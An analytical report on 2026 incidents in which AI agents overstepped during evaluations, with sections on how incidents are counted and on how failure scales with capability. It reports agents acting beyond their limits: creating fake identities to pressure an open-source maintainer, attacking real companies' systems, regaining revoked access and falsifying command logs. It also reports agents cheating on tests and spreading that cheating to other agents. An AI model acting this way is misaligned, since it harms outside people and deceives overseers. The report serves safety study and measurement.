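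### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI tests how much damage a model could do in the hands of a skilled attacker, so it deliberately gave its agents internet access and had the developers' cybersecurity filters turned off. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks that the agents were supposed to break into. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026.

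In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to other people, one of whom became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

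The report gives enough figures to work out a rate for two of the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. The nine runs by Mythos 5 may therefore reflect far fewer than nine separate decisions to overstep. If the two leading models were equally prone to this behaviour, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about one time in fifty, but that figure assumes independent runs.

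The test conditions could also have differed between models. AISI misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to exceed its scope to solve the task. The published summary does not show how those runs, or the two simulated networks, were divided among the models. Mythos 5 may also have been better able to carry out such a plan than some of the five models that did not. The table is a reason to investigate Mythos 5 further, but it is weak evidence that the model is seven times as likely to overstep as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol agents at OpenAI took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

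AISI also recorded unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so impossible tasks cannot explain every case.

It is less clear whether these agents broke a rule than it was at OpenAI. AISI had allowed them internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to stay off other sites or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought models with safety training would need such instructions. Nobody had authorised an agent to invent people and pressure a volunteer, but no explicit instruction forbade it.

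### Claude on systems that should have been offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's live systems. Each incident affected a different organisation, and all three involved the test environment of Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for Anthropic. The incidents covered six runs, four of them against the same organisation, and the earliest took place in April (Willison, 2026).

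Claude's prompts stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs and that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. An internal research model attacked other outside systems.

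An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for a fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and which Anthropic added later. The July search had missed it because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from test runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

BTW Media rightly warns against dividing six runs by 141,006 to get a failure rate of about 0.004%. The runs differed in model, task, date and how much opportunity the model had to reach anything real. If an agent never encountered a real system during a run, that run is not evidence that it would have left one alone. A more useful rate would count only the runs in which Claude encountered an outside system it could have attacked, but that number can't be determined from Anthropic's review total. The fourth incident also shows that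 the original count was incomplete.

Under new rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, such tests must run without internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each one begins. These rules would have prevented all four incidents, regardless of the models' tendencies.

### Whether the agents took the targets for real

One explanation for all these incidents is that testers designed their tests badly and the models followed the scenarios they were given. The testers told the models to hack, ran them without filters, and in some cases used a prompt that described a simulation. The models in the blackmail experiments may also have been role-playing.

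This explanation fits the Anthropic incidents best. A model that believes it is in a simulation with no internet will reasonably assume that any website it reaches is part of the exercise. The only limit in its instructions was a false statement about its surroundings, so its behaviour is little evidence of whether it respects limits. Even so, a model can notice that something is wrong despite the false prompt. BTW Media describes a Claude run that had already found credentials and a way into a real application when it concluded that the account it had reached was unrelated to the challenge, and stopped.

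AISI says its evidence is mixed. It can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought they were fictional. Someone trying to deceive a real maintainer would edit old posts to look harmless, but a model playing an attacker in a game might do the same. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the incident shows the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely.

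Poor test design explains the OpenAI case least well. OpenAI's agents identified Hugging Face as an outside company, wrote that it was beyond their scope, and in some cases used the word "real". They continued because other agents were doing so, because their own task was impossible, or because another agent had given permission. Poor test design explains why they were stuck and how they got out, but not why they continued after noting that Hugging Face was beyond their scope.

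A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what it believes. A more direct test would rerun the ExploitGym agents with a harmless copy of Hugging Face. The prompt would tell half of them that every system they could reach was simulated, and the other half that some belonged to real companies. If agents in the second group mostly stopped, mistaken belief would deserve more of the blame. OpenAI's hundredfold drop does not settle this, because the product settings changed both the instructions and the surrounding software at once.

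Some critics doubted OpenAI's motives for describing the incident so dramatically. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the first announcement was mainly public relations. AI companies benefit when people hear how capable their models are, and OpenAI called the incident unprecedented in its announcement. But Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In its later report, OpenAI also made the unflattering admission that staff saw warning signs in May and let a compromised test continue in June.

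### Noticing and stopping

The organisations differed greatly in how long they took to notice.

| Incident | Agents acted | Operators recognised it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI, after the tests resumed | From 8 July | 20 July | 12 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | July | 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 7 months |

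AISI's security team spotted traffic leaving through a network that hides its origin. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. Its agents had already had three days to act, because AISI had no live monitoring of the tests. Anthropic's runs had ended long before anyone looked at them.

OpenAI found it harder to stop its agents. Its repair in early July closed their route to the internet and erased their message board, but the agents had replaced both by the end of the day after testing resumed. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 faced a similar problem when MCAS kept reversing their corrections. Unlike MCAS, OpenAI's agents were not following a fixed rule when they undid the repair, and METR's account gives no sign that they were trying to avoid being shut down. They looked for internet access again to use in their tasks, so their resistance was a side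 effect of pursuing those tasks. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that their access had stopped working and waited.

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator rights. Ending an agent's run doesn't remove the tools and information it has saved for others.

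OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A total response time of one hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of a day to extend their access.

But the rule depends on staff knowing everything that is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down. Six days later they found and shut down another version.

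## How incidents are counted and graded

METR counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's timeline of the attack covers roughly 17,600 separate actions. A tally of AI failures could therefore record the same event as 1, 700 or 17,600 incidents, depending on whether it counts attacks, agents or actions.

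### What a count needs before it shows a trend

A count shows a trend only if its compilers keep to one definition of an incident and look for cases in the same way throughout. They also need a denominator, a measure of how many chances there were for something to go wrong. For agents this could be hours of use. The number of incidents that reach a database depends on all of these:

*recorded incidents = hours of agent use × incidents per hour × share that people report × share of reports that the search finds*

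If people use agents twice as much and become 50% more likely to report a problem, the incident count triples even though the agents behave exactly as before. Most readers of a rising count want to know the number of incidents per hour of use, but outsiders lack the data to calculate it.

Databases that draw on news stories have trouble with several of these terms. The AI Incident Database added 109 records between February and April 2026, though some describe events from outside those months (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). It added 148 in the next three months, according to a later roundup by Atherton. Editors working through a backlog could account for this 36% rise.

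The OECD, which monitors AI incidents in the news, notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can also mislead, because it falls whenever journalists write more about AI in general.

### Searching X for misbehaving agents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looks for cases that never reach the news. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Centre searched X for the five months from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

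1. They collected posts that mentioned AI together with a word related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. It kept 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which an ordinary error is the less plausible explanation. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
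4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, first by similar wording and then by product and type of action, and checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. They left out experiments. This gave 698 incidents.

The paper's summary calls the 183,420 posts transcripts, but at that stage they were only posts that a cheap model had flagged as promising. The 698 incidents also include some that are not scheming, because the researchers count "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes openly acting against a user's wishes and concealing something without any conflicting goal.

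Of the 698 incidents, 516 (almost three quarters) scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, and 29 scored 7. One incident, MJ Rathbun's attack on a maintainer, scored 8, and none scored 9. Raising the minimum score from 5 to 6 would have reduced the count to 182, so the total depends heavily on how the model separates a 4 from a 5.

To test the scoring, two experts graded 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that Claude is a better judge than an expert, because a joint score averages out some of each expert's quirks and is therefore easier to match. The test also did not cover the 3.2 million posts that the cheaper model had discarded.

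The count seems to include some ordinary mistakes. One of the paper's main examples of harm is the loss of the DataTalks.Club database, although the agent announced its plan and its operator agreed to it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions may explain such deletions better than scheming.

### What remains of a 4.9-fold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. People were also posting more about AI misbehaviour in general, since the number of posts that passed the first screening rose from 31,159 to 53,449, or 1.7-fold. Dividing one increase by the other removes the effect of the extra posting:

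*(319 ÷ 65) ÷ (53,449 ÷ 31,159) ≈ 2.9*

Incidents per 1,000 screened posts therefore rose from about 2.1 to 6.0. The paper averages the daily ratios instead and gets 2.94.

This correction accounts for a growing audience for stories about misbehaving AI. It might overcorrect, because a dramatic incident prompts many further posts, which increase the number the researchers divide by. It does not account for growth in the use of agents. Between November and March, developers released several models built for agent work, along with OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents. If people were using agents 2.9 times as much by March, that alone could explain the remaining increase, with no agent becoming more likely to misbehave.

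A change in what people use AI for would have a similar effect. Someone who switches from a chatbot to a coding agent can now lose files, and can post a screenshot of the command log when that happens. Their posts would contain better evidence than before, so more of them would score 5.

The increase is far too large to be a chance fluctuation in the daily counts, but a significance test can't distinguish between these causes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't reliably track changes in propensity, because they don't know how many times a model could have schemed and did not. They compare their data to reports from the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which patients use to report suspected reactions to medicines. A surge of Yellow Cards is a good reason to investigate a drug, but it doesn't measure the rate of side effects.

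### The Observatory's record July

The think tank now runs this search as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the Observatory counted 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 in total by 9 August. In some cases, agents inserted fake user messages into a conversation to give themselves permission.

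Most headlines reported that incidents had nearly doubled in a month to a record. The daily averages look less dramatic.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July was about as bad as February and March, and the doubling came after an unusually quiet June. The 30 days up to 7 August set the record with 338 incidents, beating a March peak of 10.5 a day. If that peak also covered 30 days, it amounts to about 315 incidents, and chance could easily produce the difference. If people used agents more in July than in March, reported incidents per hour of use may have fallen.

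In July, AI agents breaking out of tests also became international news. Those incidents should have added little to the count directly, since the method excludes experiments. But people who had read about them may have been quicker to notice an agent's misbehaviour and post a screenshot.

The dates limit how much of the rise publicity can explain. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July. If the first 15 days of July were like June, they produced about 79 incidents, which leaves 227 for the other 16 days, or 14 a day. Publicity alone would have had to multiply reporting by 2.7 almost at once. The 30-day figure implies about 74 incidents in the first week of August, or fewer than 11 a day. Reporting would therefore have dropped in the same week that AISI published its own incident and OpenAI revealed more about the earlier one. That could have happened if public interest faded quickly,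 but publicity more likely explains only part of the rise.

The release of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose users complained about deleted files that month, plausibly caused some of the rest of the rise. Daily counts for July, with the number of posts screened, would show whether the rise began before 16 July and how much of it came from extra posting.

The Observatory also reported that a growing proportion of incidents show more severe deception and conflict with users' intentions, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). General publicity is less likely to distort a proportion than a total, but it could still inflate the proportion if it mainly made people more likely to post the most alarming cases.

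### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR studied far fewer cases and graded how serious each one was. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, grew out of its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment that AI companies took part in during February and March 2026. By June, before the July intrusions, the catalogue contained 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

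Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 came from public documents, and two were shared anonymously by companies. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as the blackmail experiments.

The catalogue's 44 incidents don't show how common such behaviour is, because METR chose cases it found interesting. In its own tests alone, METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. The catalogue also can't be used to rank developers. Anthropic's safety documents supplied 21 of the incidents and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, but this may only mean that Anthropic published more cases in enough detail to include.

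METR grades each incident on two four-tier scales, one for overreach and one for deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection. The tiers depend on how much oversight an operator would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. The scales suit the study of control because a grader can place an incident without deciding what the agent wanted.

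Claude Opus 4.7 then positions each incident within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would be to detect reliably. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's material on Opus 4.7, so the model may have graded its own conduct. Any leniency would change an incident's position only within its tier.

Twenty-five of the incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the deception could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. A few approached the severity of what agents would have to do to set up a small operation without their developer's permission. METR thinks the agents were far from able to keep such an operation running against a determined effort to shut it down.

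No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the operators had used it. But METR could only include incidents that somebody had noticed, so the catalogue is skewed toward detectable ones. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

Events in July tested the condition in METR's conclusion, because OpenAI had monitors but was not using them on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Some of those agents also falsified records of their commands, and a monitor that trusted those records could have missed the falsification.

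### IST's warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology grades the overall danger on six levels, much as governments grade the threat of terrorism. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues base the levels on seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

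| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across production incidents, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
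| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

In February the three authors declined to say which level the world had reached. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at level 2. It reasoned that they had spread from test environments to production systems and all showed the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources.

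The written criteria seem to support a higher level. IST itself found three indicators in AISI's most serious case: unauthorised resources, deception and manipulation. Two in the same system are enough for level 3. This case had three, and the agent also edited its old posts to look harmless, which together match part of the description of level 4. It is unclear whether that is enough for level 4, because the wording doesn't specify whether a case must meet everything in the first group of level 4 criteria, including widespread incidents in production.

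The incident could also be graded level 1, because the agents were taking part in controlled tests and only their victims' systems were in production. IST counts this as deployment, but a reader could reasonably take "production incident" to mean one caused by an AI system in live use.

The two-indicator criterion is probably too easy to meet. The February paper describes laboratory experiments in which the same models showed both scheming and self-preservation. Taken literally, the criterion would have put the world at level 3 because of those experiments, before any incident in live use, although level 1 is supposed to cover findings that come only from research. The indicators also overlap, since an agent that invents people to pressure a volunteer is both deceiving and manipulating. Level 2 is therefore IST's judgement of a small group of incidents, and another analyst could apply the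 same table and arrive at level 3.

### What each source misses

| Source | Where its cases come from | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Public posts on X | Failures nobody notices, confidential work, and tests |
| METR's catalogue | METR's tests and companies' disclosures | Most ordinary users' cases, and companies that publish little |
| IST's levels | Incidents already made public | How often incidents happen, and whatever stays private |
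| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Mainly news reports | Technical failures that do little visible harm |

Most of the Observatory's cases in 2026 came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The Observatory could easily miss an agent that misfiles a hospital's records, because the staff might not recognise what had happened and probably could not post the records if they did. The Observatory expects its figures to be underestimates for reasons like this, and its total probably is too low. The undercount would not distort the trend if people reported a constant share of incidents, but the trend becomes unreliable when that share changes.

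The news-based databases undercount more severely. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. The OECD's monitor records the Observatory's 300 or so July incidents as a single event, in an entry called *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

None of these sources can include incidents that companies find in their own logs and do not disclose. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in mid-September, when it introduced a framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Ten days later, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. It described the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

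An episode in a company's log may be far more trivial than an incident it announces, so the ratio of tens of thousands to six does not measure concealment. The autumn figures are also poor evidence that agents were getting worse. After July the companies had strong reasons to search old records, and a thorough search finds old misbehaviour as well as new. Anthropic's fourth incident, for example, was about seven months old when staff found it.

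The companies know how much people use their agents, so they have the missing denominator. They could count incidents per million hours for each model and publish the rate with their definition of an incident. Without a common standard, though, the company with the best monitoring might report the highest rate. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. If so, better detection should make the published numbers rise for a while even if the agents improve.

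## How failure changes with capability: models and measurements

Incident counts mix the behaviour of agents with how much people use them and how closely people watch. To learn whether more capable systems fail more, researchers give the same tasks to systems of different strength. The results look contradictory at first, mainly because the experiments measure different things. At least four quantities can change as a system becomes more capable:

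- how often it oversteps
- how often an overstep succeeds
- how much harm a success does
- how hard the system is to stop

Roughly, they combine like this:

*expected harm = oversteps × chance that each succeeds × damage per minute × minutes until someone stops it*

A newer agent can overstep less often than an older one and still do more damage. Suppose the older agent oversteps in one task out of 100, and 5% of those attempts achieve anything. Over 10,000 tasks, it oversteps 100 times and succeeds 5 times. The newer agent oversteps in only one task out of 1,000, but 80% of those attempts succeed, so over 10,000 tasks it oversteps 10 times and succeeds 8 times. Its developer could truthfully report a tenfold improvement in behaviour, even though its customers would suffer more damage than before.

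It is also hard for outside observers to distinguish how often models attempt something from how often they succeed. For example, earlier OpenAI models gave up at a sandbox barrier that a later model got past.

### Smooth improvement that looks like a threshold

Suppose serious harm requires 20 consecutive steps, and a mistake at any step ends the attempt. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*²⁰.

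| Success rate per step | Average number of steps that would fail, out of 20 | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The agent in this table improves gradually, making fewer mistakes in each row. Counting mistakes could reveal the trend early, but an observer who recorded only completed chains would see the agent go from almost harmless to dangerous. In 100 tests of the weakest agent, there is nearly a one-in-three chance of no completed chains, and the observer might conclude that the agent cannot complete one.

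Retrying can improve an agent's chance of success as much as greater skill does. If the weakest agent may try each step a second time, its success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and its chance of finishing rises from 1% to 44%. An agent with a rate of 0.95 and no retries has a lower chance of finishing. Each step also gives operators another chance to notice the agent, and a monitor that catches only one step in 20 would interrupt almost two-thirds of such chains. Real steps are not independent, however, and an agent that lacks some skill may fail at every step that needs it, no matter how often it tries.

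The same calculation is behind a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to earn a point, its score is roughly its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the power of the number of digits.

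Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at abilities that others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of these appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

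These experiments measured success at ordinary tasks, and the explanation has not accounted for every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey of the debate, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, models trained identically from different random starting points can split into two distinct groups instead of spreading around an average. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. Strict scoring does not easily explain these changes.

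The all-or-nothing score is often the right one for preventing harm, because completing 19 steps out of 20 may do no damage. Schaeffer and colleagues' result means that testers may be able to predict a jump in this score by measuring progress on the separate steps, but it does not show that the jump is harmless.

### Failures that cause further failures

Some thresholds do not depend on the choice of score. Suppose that each failure causes *R* further failures on average, perhaps because other agents copy it. One initial failure then leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*², and so on:

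*expected total = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)*

The total is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *R* reaches 1, the sum has no finite value. A real outbreak can still die out early by chance, but otherwise it continues until it runs out of agents to affect or someone intervenes. Raising *R* from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the average outbreak from about three failures to ten, while raising it by the same amount from 0.9 to 1.1 means an outbreak can spread through the whole system.

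*R* can rise without any change in the model. If each failure reaches *n* agents and each of them repeats it with probability *c*, then *R = n × c*. A company that lets twice as many agents read a shared log doubles *R*, and tests of a single agent will not detect the increase.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how readily agents copy each other's cheating, using 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

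When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record also made two other models cheat more. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The agents apparently treated a description of how their code would be checked as permission to cheat, although their instructions still prohibited it.

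Other experiments in the series tested how hard overstepping is to stop once it has started. A line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if nobody had accepted the cheat, when 20% of agents still cheated, but 82% did so after an acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. That figure is hard to interpret because a similar share of agents had cheated in the first teams, which had no example to copy.

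One experiment allows a rough estimate of *R*. Agents saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, with no labels showing which work had been accepted. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. If every cheat reached six agents who had not seen one before, *R* would be about 4.6 without a warning, 0.9 with one and 0.15 with two. Without a warning, cheating would spread without limit, while with one it would die out after an average total of ten cases. The true values are probably somewhat lower, since a few of these agents would have cheated without an example, but the difference between no warning and two is far too large for that to matter.

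Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and nobody labelled any submission. The share of the other agents that cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. If the honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12% in that time. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

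Copying cannot explain all of the cheating. In a network with 191 free agents, 11% is about 21 agents. Only six of them could see the planted cheater, so at least 15 must have started by themselves. Vaid found one likely reason in a separate test, where watching six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. *R* therefore depends so heavily on the task that no single value can describe a model.

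*R* also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so its *R* in this setting would be close to zero however many agents shared the record. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Stopping an outbreak of cheating may be easier than one would expect from the copying rates, because new agents mostly did not pick up the habit. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. Replacing the agents would help a good deal, provided that the replacements aren't given the old record.

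### Optimising a proxy more strongly

Goodhart's law predicts harm when a system optimises a proxy too strongly, but not whether the harm arrives gradually. Two studies from 2022 measured this harm as lost performance on the designers' actual goal, and their results differed on whether the loss was gradual.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and a video game. They gave the agents nine slightly wrong goals, or proxies, and varied the size of the models. For five of the nine proxies, larger models did better on the proxy and worse on the true goal. In four of those five cases the change was sudden, which they call a phase transition.

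In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed. Small models slowed the highway traffic slightly to let a car merge. Larger models stopped the merging car so that the many cars already on the highway could keep moving fast. This raised the average speed, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

This jump is hard to attribute to strict scoring, because journey time is a continuous measure and the larger models had switched to a different strategy. But three of the four transitions came from the traffic simulator, so the evidence is narrower than the count suggests. In the blood sugar case, the harm grew gradually. In the video game, better agents also did better on the true goal.

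Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found smooth curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" model to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked what happened to the gold score. Their measure of optimisation is *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the original model. Writing *G* for the gain in the gold score, they found:

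*choosing the best of n answers: G = d(α − βd)*

*reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)*

The coefficient α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. In the formula for choosing the best answer, the gain peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at *d* = 2.5. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a *d* of about 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 raises it only to about 3.2. An operator could therefore pass the peak slowly and without any obvious sign, because the proxy score would still be rising.

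Both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy models grew, except α in reinforcement learning, which hardly changed. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Enlarging the answering model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make over-optimisation worse. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same *d*. The amount of training data did have a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies were hardly better than chance.

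A plausible reason the two studies differ is that their models had different kinds of choices. Language models that optimise their answers can make them slightly longer or more agreeable, so the loss builds up gradually. In the traffic simulator, a model could discover a very different plan that happened to score well. If this explanation is right, agents that act in an environment are more likely to cause sudden harm than chatbots that write answers, though neither study tested this.

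Later work supports the smooth curves and extends them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate proxy model, although another simple curve fitted about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of human comparisons *M* and the permitted divergence *K*:

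*gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)*

They proved upper and lower bounds of this form in a simplified model. They then tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. It implies that ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 to a trillion. Developers who optimise harder therefore cannot count on a proportional increase in ratings to maintain safety.

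### Consistent and erratic failures

A system that makes the same mistake every time poses a different problem from one that makes a new mistake on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking models the same questions at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the part of the error that recurs in every attempt, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and the tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety.

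Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Model size had a less consistent effect. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

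Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes less erratic overall. Suppose a small model's error is 10, of which 6 is bias and 4 is variance, and a larger model's error is 4, of which 1 is bias and 3 is variance. The larger model is both less biased and less erratic, but its incoherence is 75% rather than 40% because bias fell by a larger proportion than variance.

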